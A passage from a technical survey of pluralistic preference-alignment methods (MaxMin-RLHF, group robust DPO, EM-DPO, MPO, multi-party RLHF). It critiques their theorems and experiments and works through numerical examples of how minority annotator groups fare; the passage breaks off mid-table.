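Here $\eta_u$ is group $u$'s share of the annotators, $D$ limits the size of the features, and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive group $u$ is. For a chosen group $j$ other than $u$, $\epsilon$ is the distance between $u$ and $j$ minus the largest distance between $j$ and any group other than $u$. If $u$ is 0.5 away from $j$ and the only other group is 0.1 away from $j$, then $\epsilon$ is 0.4.

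The bound gives no information about a group for which $\epsilon$ is not positive. It also depends more on a group's distinctiveness than on its size, because $1 - \eta_u$ rises only from 0.8 to almost 1 as the group shrinks from 20% of annotators to almost none.

The proof assumes that a single reward can reproduce the pooled choices exactly, which is generally false with three or more responses. Suppose half the annotators give three responses rewards of 0, 2 and 4, and the other half are indifferent. The pooled choices between neighboring responses imply a reward gap of 0.80, which would put the first and last responses 1.60 apart, but the pooled choices between those two imply a gap of only 1.05.

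### What the theorem establishes

The main theorem concerns the trained policy. Write $F_u(\pi)$ for the expected reward minus the KL penalty, computed with group $u$'s reward, and $\pi_u^*$ for the policy that maximizes it. The alignment gap is $F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi)$. For the policy that ordinary RLHF produces, the theorem states that

$$\text{gap}_u \ge \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi} \cdot \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2},$$

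where $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features and $L_\pi$ is one divided by the lowest probability that the policies give to any response.

The proof in the appendix does not support this bound. It bounds the gap from below by a multiple of the squared distance $\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u^* \rVert^2$ and then substitutes the earlier result. That should give $\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2/(16D^2)$, but the last line squares only the $4D$. Since $\epsilon$ and $1-\eta_u$ are at most 1, leaving them unsquared makes the published bound too strong. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta_u = 0.2$, the numerator should be 0.0064 instead of 0.08. An earlier line also omits a square on $L_\pi$. For long texts, where any particular response is extremely improbable, $L_\pi$ is so large that the corrected bound is practically zero.

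The proof also omits the terms in $Z(x)$ when it replaces the difference between two policies' log-probabilities with the difference between their rewards divided by $\beta$. This error affects the logic as well as the size of the bound. If two rewards differ only by a constant, they produce identical policies, so the true gap is zero, but the inequality in the proof still gives a positive gap.

The basic claim survives all this. Substituting the formula for the optimal policy into $F_u$ gives an exact expression, which is not in the paper:

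$$F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi) = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_u^*).$$

The gap is therefore positive whenever the shared policy differs from the group's ideal one. In the 80/20 example, with $\beta = 0.5$ and a reference policy that chooses each response half the time, training on the pooled reward produces a policy that chooses A 89% of the time. The gap is 1.79 for the minority and 0.07 for the majority.

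Chakraborty and colleagues have had to correct the theorem before. Rui Yang and Han Zhao found a bug in the proof of the bound on reward parameters, and in a December 2024 revision Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the published bounds, which used a weighted sum of a group's distances from the other groups.

*MaxMin-RLHF* calls the theorem an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward, which seems too strong. No single policy, including the max-min policy, can match two different ideals. In the example, if both groups give a reward of zero to the response they like less, the max-min policy produces A half the time, and each group's gap is 0.76. The max-min policy is also itself optimal for a single reward. *MPO* (2025) states that it results from training on a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, using the weights for which the best achievable result is lowest. The minority in the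 example does badly because pooling the annotators weights each group by its size.

### Clustering the annotators

With one reward $r_u$ per cluster, the objective of Chakraborty and colleagues is

$$\max_\pi \left\{\min_u\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r_u(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right\}.$$

The designer rarely knows who belongs to which cluster, so they learn the clusters and the rewards together with a form of expectation-maximization. After the designer fixes the number of clusters and supplies an initial reward model for each, the algorithm alternates between two steps:

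1. Assign each annotator to the cluster whose reward model gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices together.
2. Refit each cluster's reward model on the choices of the annotators now in it.

For example, suppose one reward model gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 to an annotator's three choices, and another gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The products are 0.224 and 0.270, so the annotator joins the second cluster. Each annotator is assigned entirely to one cluster, even when the products are this close.

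This requires a record of who made each choice and several choices from each person. Suppose two equally large clusters have opposite tastes, and members of each choose their favorite kind of response 73% of the time. Even with perfect reward models, the algorithm would put 27% of annotators in the wrong cluster after one choice each, 12% after five and 3% after fifteen.

In each round of policy training, the algorithm estimates every cluster's expected reward under the current policy and picks the cluster with the lowest. It then makes one update to increase that cluster's reward minus the KL penalty, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that changes the policy in small steps. The other clusters don't influence the update, so MaxMin-RLHF returns to the abrupt switching that Sagawa and colleagues had smoothed out with group weights.

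### Movie reviews and simulated annotators

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write movie reviews. The annotators were simulated. A majority of 80% preferred whichever review a sentiment classifier scored as more positive, and a minority of 20% always preferred the shorter one. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short.

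This is an easy test for a max-min rule because the two preferences barely conflict. The majority was nearly indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment, so a short positive review satisfies both groups. The result shows that training on a pooled reward can leave a minority preference unmet even when meeting it would take almost nothing from the majority, but it doesn't show how the max-min rule handles a real conflict.

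The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and simulated the annotators with GPT-4. Three datasets each had two groups with contrasting instructions:

| Dataset | Group A prefers responses that are | Group B prefers responses that are |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | clear to an elementary school student | clear only to a PhD student in the field |
| P2 | concise | very informative |
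| P3 | friendly and funny | unfriendly |

Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. With the number of clusters set to two, the algorithm sorted all users correctly after four iterations. This was easier than sorting real annotators, because users in the same group shared an instruction and differed only through the randomness of GPT-4's answers. Real annotators would differ by degrees, and nobody would know the right number of clusters.

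To show what happens to a minority under a single reward, Chakraborty and colleagues varied the group sizes on P1 and measured how often the reward model predicted each group's choices:

| Ratio of majority to minority | Minority | Majority | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.704 | 0.668 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.488 | 0.728 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.452 | 0.724 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.420 | 0.716 | 0.568 |

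The minority's accuracy falls from 0.704 to 0.488 by the time the ratio reaches 2:1, which is most of its total loss. At 10:1 it is 0.420, worse than guessing, so training on this reward would tend to push responses away from what the minority wants. The last column is the plain average of the other two, so it gives the groups equal weight. In a population that was really 10:1, overall accuracy would be about 0.69, slightly higher than with balanced groups, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice the minority's loss.

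The final test compared the trained models with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, and GPT-4 judged which response each group would prefer. The table shows each trained model's win rate in percent. For the single-reward models, the ratio is the size of group A to that of group B.

| Model | P1, A | P1, B | P2, A | P2, B | P3, A | P3, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
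| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 51.97 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

The fairest comparison is with the 1:1 model, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the cluster rewards from an even mix of users. MaxMin scores higher in all six columns, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. With 50 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so none of these differences is convincing by itself. The six columns are also not independent evidence, because both groups in a dataset judge the same models.

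One model also beats the original both for users who want friendly responses and for users who want unfriendly ones, which is odd. Perhaps GPT-4 also rewarded general quality, which both groups would like. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and judged the results, so any quirk in how it interprets the instructions would affect both steps. The stronger evidence in the table is that group B does worse under a single reward as its share falls. This happens in all three datasets, though not smoothly.

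### When the minority is very small

The MaxMin model was apparently trained on balanced groups, so this experiment doesn't show how the method treats a rare group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the movie-review setup with minorities of 1% to 20%. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as the minority's share fell, and the two groups came close to parity only when that share was about 20%.

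MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each cluster of annotators. The error bound for a cluster's reward shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of choices its annotators made, so a cluster with a hundredth as much data as another has an error bound ten times as large. Max-min training can give the smaller cluster complete priority and still serve it badly, because it optimizes a poor estimate of its annotators' preferences.

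Mukherjee and colleagues therefore learn one set of features from everyone's choices, and only the weights on those features differ between groups. A group that likes short positive reviews can then benefit from what other groups' choices reveal about shortness. They tested this on new versions of the movie task and on grade-school math problems, where the minority mostly preferred solutions that use guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. A max-min policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on math.

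| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: shared features | Math: MaxMin | Math: shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Shared features help most when the minority is small, but on the math problems they do slightly worse than separate rewards when the minority is 15% or more. The math results for MaxMin are erratic, with a lower score at 5% than at 1%, so any single score is weak evidence. The groups in these experiments were assigned beforehand, so clustering errors could not make the results worse.

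### The missing zero point

Another problem, which more data would not solve, is that choice data don't determine how one cluster's rewards compare with another's. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward in a cluster leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. The same is true if the added amount varies from prompt to prompt. This is harmless in ordinary RLHF, because a constant cancels when $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities. But a max-min rule depends on which cluster has the lowest reward, and the constants can change which cluster that is.

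Suppose one cluster of annotators gives responses A and B rewards of 2 and 0, and a second cluster gives them rewards of 0 and 1. If the policy produces A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, and there is no KL penalty, the clusters' expected rewards are $2p$ and $1-p$. The max-min solution is $p = 1/3$, where the two are equal. Adding 1 to both of the second cluster's rewards changes its expected reward to $2-p$ and moves the solution to $p = 2/3$.

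| Constant added to cluster 2 | Cluster 2's rewards (A, B) | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 1 |

In every row, cluster 1 chooses A 88% of the time and cluster 2 chooses B 73% of the time. The recorded choices are equally likely in all four rows, but the policy ranges from always producing B to always producing A.

The KL penalty doesn't fix this. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives each response half the probability, the solutions in the two middle rows are still exactly 1/3 and 2/3. In the weighted sum described in *MPO*, a constant that has no effect on anyone's choices raises cluster 1's weight from 10% to 56%.

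In practice, when the reward model is a neural network, the constant is largely an accident of training. Adding a bias to the network's final output does not change the Bradley–Terry loss, so the bias stays at its initial value unless some other part of the training procedure moves it. Chakraborty and colleagues describe no normalization of the rewards in the main text or the appendix, and they provide no link to their code. It is therefore unclear what zero points their reward models had, or how often the cluster with the lowest reward was really the worst served.

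Mukherjee and colleagues recognize that a group's choices determine its reward only up to a constant. They assume that rewards are linear in a fixed set of features, which they say makes comparisons between groups well defined. But the constant then depends on how the features are defined, which is also arbitrary. Suppose one feature measures brevity. Defining it as minus the number of words or as 100 minus the number of words gives identical choice probabilities, but the second definition raises each group's reward by 100 times the weight it puts on brevity. The group that cares most about brevity would therefore look much better off under the second definition.

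They also claim that the group with the lowest reward is always the one whose ideal policy is most spread out over the possible responses. This is not true for rewards in general. If two groups' rewards for two responses are (2, 0) and (11, 10), the second group's ideal policy is more spread out, but the first group has the lower reward under every policy. Their estimate of how much data max-min training needs relies on this claim, so the estimate is doubtful unless something else fixes the zero point of each group's rewards.

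### How consistency becomes a unit

The choices also set the unit of a learned reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between two responses is the log-odds that an annotator chooses one over the other, so it measures how consistently a cluster chooses. Consistency may reflect how much people care, but it also falls when they are in a hurry, the responses are hard to compare, or the cluster mixes people with different tastes.

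Whether consistency helps or hurts a cluster depends on where the designer sets the zero point of the reward scale. In the next table, cluster 1 always prefers A by 2 units, while cluster 2's preference for B varies in strength. The last two columns give the probability that the max-min policy assigns to B without a KL penalty.

| How often cluster 2 chooses B | Reward difference | Zero at each cluster's worst response | Zero at each cluster's best response |
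|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 0.1 | 95% | 5% |
| 73% | 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 88% | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 98% | 4 | 33% | 67% |

If each cluster's reward is set to zero at its worst response, the rule compares gains, and a cluster that barely prefers B gets it 95% of the time. If the zero is at the best response, the rule compares regrets, and the result favors the more consistent cluster. Neither seems a sensible way to divide influence between annotators who may care equally. Some later methods divide each cluster's reward by its range, so that the result doesn't depend on the reward's units.

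If annotators never contradict themselves, the unit of reward is not well defined. In the GPT-2 experiment, the simulated minority always chose the shorter review. Once a reward model ranks all such pairs correctly, multiplying its rewards by any number greater than 1 lowers the loss, so the scale of the rewards depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large parameters.

The theorem in *MaxMin-RLHF* avoids half of this problem because the alignment gap is a regret. A constant added to the group's reward appears in both $F_u(\pi_u^*)$ and $F_u(\pi)$ and cancels. It does not cancel in the training objective, which compares reward levels. In the example with rewards of (2, 0) and (0, 1), minimizing the largest gap without a penalty gives A a probability of 2/3, whatever constants one adds, whereas maximizing the smallest expected reward gives it 1/3 with the rewards as written.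 Chakraborty and colleagues thus use regret to diagnose the problem but train on reward levels. Training on the gap would remove the dependence on the zero point, but it would require estimating each cluster's ideal policy and would still depend on the unit.

### Too few clusters, or too many

The designer must set the number of clusters in advance, and Chakraborty and colleagues tested the algorithm only with the correct number. With too few clusters, people with different preferences share a reward model, and the problem the method was meant to solve reappears within the cluster. With only one cluster, the method is ordinary RLHF. Suppose 40 annotators want response A, 15 want B and 5 want C. With two clusters, the algorithm might put the last two groups together, and their shared reward would mainly reflect the 15 who want B. The max-min rule might give this cluster priority as the worst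 off, while the 5 who want C are no better represented than in a pooled reward.

Choosing too many clusters leaves less data for each reward model, so every model becomes less accurate. Splitting a uniform group in two can also give it more influence, even though its members want the same things as before. This is because separately trained reward models generally have different arbitrary constants, and only the lower of the two rewards can affect the minimum. If the two models were identical, the split would change nothing.

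An extra cluster may also collect annotators who choose at random. The reward that best predicts their choices gives every response the same value. If a cluster with rewards of (0, 0) is added to the clusters with (2, 0) and (0, 1), the lowest expected reward is zero under every policy. Only the KL penalty then differs between policies, so the best policy is the reference policy. A few careless annotators could thus cancel the effect of preference training for everyone, much as the coin-flip client controlled the model in agnostic federated learning. If their rewards happened to be (5, 5) instead, the same annotators would have no influence.

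## Group robust preference optimization: max-min without a reward model

MaxMin-RLHF compares clusters of annotators by learned rewards, and the zero points of those rewards are arbitrary. A language model can also learn directly from annotators' choices, without a reward model. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues apply the max-min rule to this kind of training in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024). They abbreviate their method as GRPO, but GRPO now usually means group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm unrelated to groups of annotators.

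### Direct preference optimization

The previous section gave the policy $\pi$ that maximizes the expected reward minus the KL penalty. One can solve that formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses and cancels, so the loss depends only on the policy:

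$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta h_\pi\right)\right], \qquad h_\pi = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training raises the log-probability of the chosen response $y_w$ by 5 and lowers that of the rejected response $y_l$ by 5. Then $\beta h_\pi = 1$, so the policy predicts the annotators' choice with 73% probability.

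Ordinary DPO pools everyone's choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that when annotators disagree, the resulting policy follows the Borda count, which ranks responses by how often they beat the others, instead of maximizing the annotators' average reward. Suppose 40% of annotators prefer response A by 8 units of reward and 60% prefer response B by 2. A's average reward is 2 units higher, but A wins only 47% of the comparisons, so DPO favors B.

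### Training for the worst group

Ramesh and colleagues assume that the designer knows each annotator's group. If $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the DPO loss on the choices of group $g$, their objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_g \mathcal{L}_g(\pi).$$

This is the group DRO objective with a preference loss in place of a classification loss. The algorithm keeps a weight $\alpha_g$ for each group. With $N$ recorded choices, $N_g$ of them from group $g$, each round has three steps:

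1. Draw one choice at random from the whole dataset and compute its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply the weight of that annotator's group by $\exp(\eta_\alpha \ell N/N_g)$, then rescale all the weights to sum to one.
3. Take a gradient step on the choice, scaled by $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for the algorithm drawing less often from small groups. Suppose one group made 900 choices and another made 100, the step size $\eta_\alpha$ is 0.1, and every loss is 0.693. A draw from the small group doubles its weight before rescaling, while a draw from the large group raises its weight by only 8%. But the algorithm draws from the large group nine times as often, and nine increases of 8% also double its weight. The factor therefore treats groups equally whatever their size, unlike the adjustment in group DRO for classification, which deliberately gives small groups extra weight.

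Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss approaches its minimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds under the conditions of the group DRO theorem, most importantly that the loss is convex in the parameters. Training only the last layer of a language model meets these conditions, but training the whole network does not. The theorem also applies to the parameters averaged over all rounds, whereas the algorithm returns those from the last round.

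### A model that knows the group

The model receives the annotator's group as part of the prompt, so it can answer the same question differently for different groups. This removes much of the conflict that MaxMin-RLHF was meant to settle. A flexible enough policy could give every group its own ideal responses, with no trade-off between them. Groups compete only because they share the network's parameters and a limited amount of training. When the model is used, the prompt must also include the user's group.

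In the first version of the paper, Ramesh and colleagues claimed that applying the max-min rule only when maximizing the reward gives the same objective. They corrected this in the NeurIPS 2024 version, where they state that applying the rule only at that step brings no benefit, because the best policy is the same as without the rule. The rule has to apply to the loss on the recorded choices.

### A shared baseline but unequal noise

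At the reference policy, $h_\pi$ is zero for every pair of responses, so every pair has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. All groups start from the same loss, so no arbitrary constant can make one of them look worse off. Minimizing the highest loss is therefore the same as maximizing the smallest improvement over the reference policy, and the level rule and the gain rule agree. An exact solution leaves no group with an average training loss above $\log 2$.

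The irreducible loss still differs between groups. The following arithmetic is original and does not come from Ramesh and colleagues. Suppose that for any pair of responses, 60% of group 1 choose the same one. The group's loss cannot fall below

$$-0.6 \log 0.6 - 0.4 \log 0.4 \approx 0.673.$$

If 95% of group 2 agree on each pair, group 2's loss can fall to about 0.199. Group 1's loss can fall by at most 0.020 and group 2's by at most 0.495, so group 1 can remain the worst group throughout training even when the model fits its preferences as well as possible.

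Once group 2's loss falls below 0.673, lowering it further does not improve the max-min objective. The loss reaches this level very early in training, when the model predicts group 2's usual choice with a probability of only 51%, while the true figure is 95%. In practice the model would keep learning group 2's preferences for a while, because that group's weight shrinks gradually.

If the model does not know the group, a nearly indifferent group can prevent training from changing the policy at all. Suppose group 1 chooses B over A 60% of the time and group 2 chooses A over B 95% of the time. Any move toward A raises group 1's loss above $\log 2$, and any move toward B raises group 2's loss above it. The max-min solution is therefore the reference policy, even though a move toward A could greatly reduce group 2's loss while raising group 1's only slightly.

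*The Sign Estimator* reports that, when people disagree, ordinary preference training can also give too much influence to weak or uncertain preferences and too little to strong ones.

Ramesh and colleagues worry that their objective may be too conservative, and offer a compromise with the average:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g \mathcal{L}_g(\pi) + \chi \max_g \mathcal{L}_g(\pi).$$

Here $\mu_g$ is a fixed weight and $\chi$ is a number between 0 and 1, so no group's total weight can fall below $(1-\chi)\mu_g$. With two groups, equal fixed weights and $\chi = 0.5$, group 2 always keeps at least a quarter of the weight, so further improvement for that group always improves the objective. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

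### Simulated groups and opinion surveys

The first experiments used two simulated groups and 300 choices, with 20 random repetitions. Ramesh and colleagues varied the groups' sizes and how easy the compared responses were to tell apart. Their method had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary DPO and than a version of DPO that weighted each choice inversely to the size of its group. Reweighting came close when the groups differed only in size, and it was identical to ordinary DPO when the groups were equally large. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the numbers in the main text.

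In the main version of this experiment, every action has the same reward for both groups. The reward is a weighted sum of four features, and the second group has the first group's features and reward weights, both swapped in the same way. The groups conflict only because the policy has to use one set of weights for both feature orders. The experiment therefore tests how the method divides a limited model between groups, not how it reconciles opposed preferences.

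The second experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,554 survey questions with the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The number of examples per country ranged from 309 for China to 712 for Japan.

This experiment replaces DPO with identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses a squared loss, $(h_\pi - 1/(2\beta))^2$. If one response always wins in the data, DPO keeps pushing the other response's probability toward zero, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap, $h_\pi = 1/(2\beta)$. At the reference policy every pair has a loss of $1/(4\beta^2)$, so here too all groups start with the same loss.

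Over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary IPO, and the gap between the best and worst groups narrowed. The algorithm raised the weights of two groups that were behind before preference training. If the plots number the countries in the order the paper lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so weighting by group size would have been the wrong way to help it.

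However, the winning response in every pair was the country's most common answer, and the losing response was another answer picked at random. An answer that 40% of a country chose counted the same as one that 95% chose. This removed disagreement within countries, so the experiment could not reveal the problem of the nearly indifferent group.

### Inferring the groups and minimizing regret

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, deal with annotators whose groups are unknown. Their first algorithm, EM-DPO, starts with several copies of the reference policy, one for each suspected type of annotator, and alternates between two steps:

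1. For each annotator, compute the probability of belonging to each type, based on how well that type's policy predicts the annotator's choices and how common the type is.
2. Retrain each policy with DPO, weighting every annotator's choices by the probability that the annotator belongs to that type.

In the previous section's example, MaxMin-RLHF assigned an annotator with probabilities of 0.224 and 0.270 entirely to the second cluster. If both types are equally common, EM-DPO instead counts this annotator 45% toward the first and 55% toward the second.

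#### Why two options may not be enough

If each person makes only one choice between two responses, no amount of data can reveal the types. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with a population in which one half's preferences are exactly the opposite of the other half's. The population then splits 50–50 on every pair of responses, just as it would if everyone were indifferent.

Choices among three responses can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose half of people give responses A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Asked for their favorite, 44% choose A, 12% choose B and 44% choose C, while indifferent people would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues apply an existing theorem from econometrics to show that such choices determine the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem requires rewards that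 are linear in known features, enough variety in the responses, and preferences that are independent of which responses a person sees. Having each person make many choices between two responses also works, but the number needed grows with the number of parameters in the reward.

#### Combining the policies

The second algorithm trains one policy to serve every type. It measures each type's regret by the reward that the type loses compared with its own policy $\pi_k$:

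$$\mathrm{Reg}_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right].$$

The method minimizes the largest regret plus the usual KL penalty, counting negative regrets as zero. It has no zero-point problem because it compares regrets.

Minimizing the maximum regret exactly takes a lot of computation, because it requires repeatedly generating text from the current policy and scoring it with every type's policy. The experiments used an approximation that takes less computation. It trains with DPO for a few batches, measures each type's regret, multiplies that type's weight by exp(step size × regret), and repeats. Annotators who probably belong to a type with high regret count more in the next batches. Because the training step lowers the DPO loss rather than the regret, the approximation may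 not reach the minimax-regret solution.

#### Results with simulated annotators

Chidambaram and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on two datasets. For GlobalOpinionQA, they simulated 1,500 annotators from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, who each answered 32 questions. Chidambaram and colleagues sampled each answer from the actual response percentages in the annotator's country, so unlike Ramesh and colleagues they preserved disagreement within countries. In the other dataset, each simulated person had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and made a single choice among short self-descriptions.

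The personality data test the claim about three options. The table shows the percentage of choices the policies predicted correctly. Where a method produced several policies, the figure is for the one that suited each personality best.

| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known personalities | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
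| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| One DPO policy for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |

A third option helped with the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but accuracy was still far lower than when the personalities were known. On the opinion data, EM-DPO's accuracy ranged from 1.7 points below ordinary DPO (Indonesia) to 2.9 points above it (Britain). This comparison gives EM-DPO an advantage, because the researchers used the evaluation data to pick the best of its policies for each country.

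For the combined policy, they report the largest regret of any inferred type:

| Method | Opinion data | Personality data |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| One DPO policy for everyone | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mix of the types' policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

Chidambaram and colleagues describe the regrets on the personality data as almost halved, which is true relative to the equal mix, but the reduction from ordinary DPO was only 17%. Regret is also measured against the types that EM-DPO inferred. EM-DPO inferred four types from the personality data, although the annotators had only three personalities, so low regret for every inferred type doesn't guarantee low regret for every real one.

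### Mixing finished policies

Max-min training with reinforcement learning can be unstable and costly. The method in *MPO*, mixing preference optimization, avoids it by combining policies after training:

1. Train a separate policy $\pi_k$ for each group or objective, with DPO or ordinary RLHF.
2. Find the weights $\lambda_k$, summing to one, that minimize the average over prompts of $\log \sum_y \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\lambda_k}$. The algorithm estimates this from responses sampled from the reference policy.
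3. Raise each policy's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiply them, and rescale the results to sum to one.

For example, if one policy produces response A 90% of the time and another produces it 40% of the time, the first gets a weight of 0.46 and the mixture produces A 69% of the time.

The weights solve a max-min problem, but only after normalizing each group's reward to $\beta \log(\pi_k/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Substituting this reward into the MaxMin-RLHF objective, a step the paper does not show, gives group $k$ a value of $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_k)$, which is the negative of the previous section's alignment gap. Mixing therefore minimizes the largest regret of any group, counting the KL penalty as part of each group's result.

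The normalization in *MPO* sets only the zero point of each group's rewards, though the paper presents it as putting rewards on a shared scale. Doubling one group's rewards would make that group's policy more extreme and change the mixture.

The main experiment trained Qwen 2.5-7B for three objectives and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare its responses with the reference model's. The table gives win rates in percent, excluding ties. Reward Soups combines the three policies with equal weights.

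| $\beta$ | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 |
| 0.1 | Reward Soups | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 |
| 0.5 | MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 |
| 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 |
| 0.5 | Reward Soups | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 |

MPO had the highest minimum at both values of $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ its lead was under two points, and all three methods made the model less helpful than the reference. The lead at $\beta = 0.5$ is more convincing, although the MaxMin-RLHF version tested used three ready-made reward models, so the methods differed in more than how they combined preferences. MPO also needs several policies in memory at once, and adding an objective means finding new weights.

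No one seems to have independently compared these methods using real annotators who disagree. The groups in the *MPO* experiments were objectives rather than people, and the other two papers constructed or simulated their annotators' choices.

### Annotators who choose at random

In the previous section, annotators who chose at random could cancel the effect of MaxMin-RLHF. Not all of the other methods share this weakness, as another original calculation shows. Suppose one group gives response A a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 0, and a second group chooses at random, so both of its rewards are 0. The reference policy produces each response half the time, and $\beta = 0.5$. The first group's ideal policy produces A 98% of the time.

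| Objective | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 50% |
| Group robust preference optimization, without the group in the prompt | 50% |
| MPO | 83% |
| Minimax regret of Chidambaram and colleagues | 98% |

Group robust preference optimization has the same weakness when the model has no group information. With MPO, the careless group still holds the policy back, because the reference policy is best for that group and any KL penalty counts as regret. Chidambaram and colleagues measure regret in reward alone, so people who are indifferent between all responses have no regret under any policy. Their rule still favors groups that choose consistently, as regret comparisons do.

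## Multi-party RLHF and groupwise distortion: each group against its own best

MaxMin-RLHF and most of its successors are methods for finding one policy that several groups can accept. Theorists have studied what such a policy can guarantee and how much a developer can learn about people's utilities from pairwise choices. A 2026 paper drops the shared policy and compares each group's outcome with the best that group could have had from any single policy.

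### A reward for every party

Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, assume that the developer knows which party made each choice. A party can be a person or a group. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a reward $R_m(x,y)$ for each party $m$. The rewards are linear in known features of the prompt and response, and all parties share a small set of underlying dimensions.
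2. Compute a confidence set for each party's reward.
3. For every candidate policy, find the lowest welfare that is consistent with these sets.
4. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

The third step makes the method avoid responses about which the data provide little information. Welfare can be the sum of the parties' rewards (utilitarian), the product of their gains (Nash) or the smallest gain. The last option is plain max-min because it has no rule for ties, although Zhong and colleagues call it leximin.

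A party's gain is its reward minus a zero point, for which they use the reward of the response it likes least:

$$R_m^0(x) = \min_y R_m(x,y).$$

This removes the arbitrary constants that troubled MaxMin-RLHF, but the units still matter for two of the three rules. Suppose party 1 gives responses A and B rewards of 2 and 0, and party 2 prefers B by an amount that varies. If the policy may choose at random, it produces A with these probabilities:

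| Party 2's rewards (A, B) | Utilitarian | Nash | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1 | 100% | 50% | 5% |
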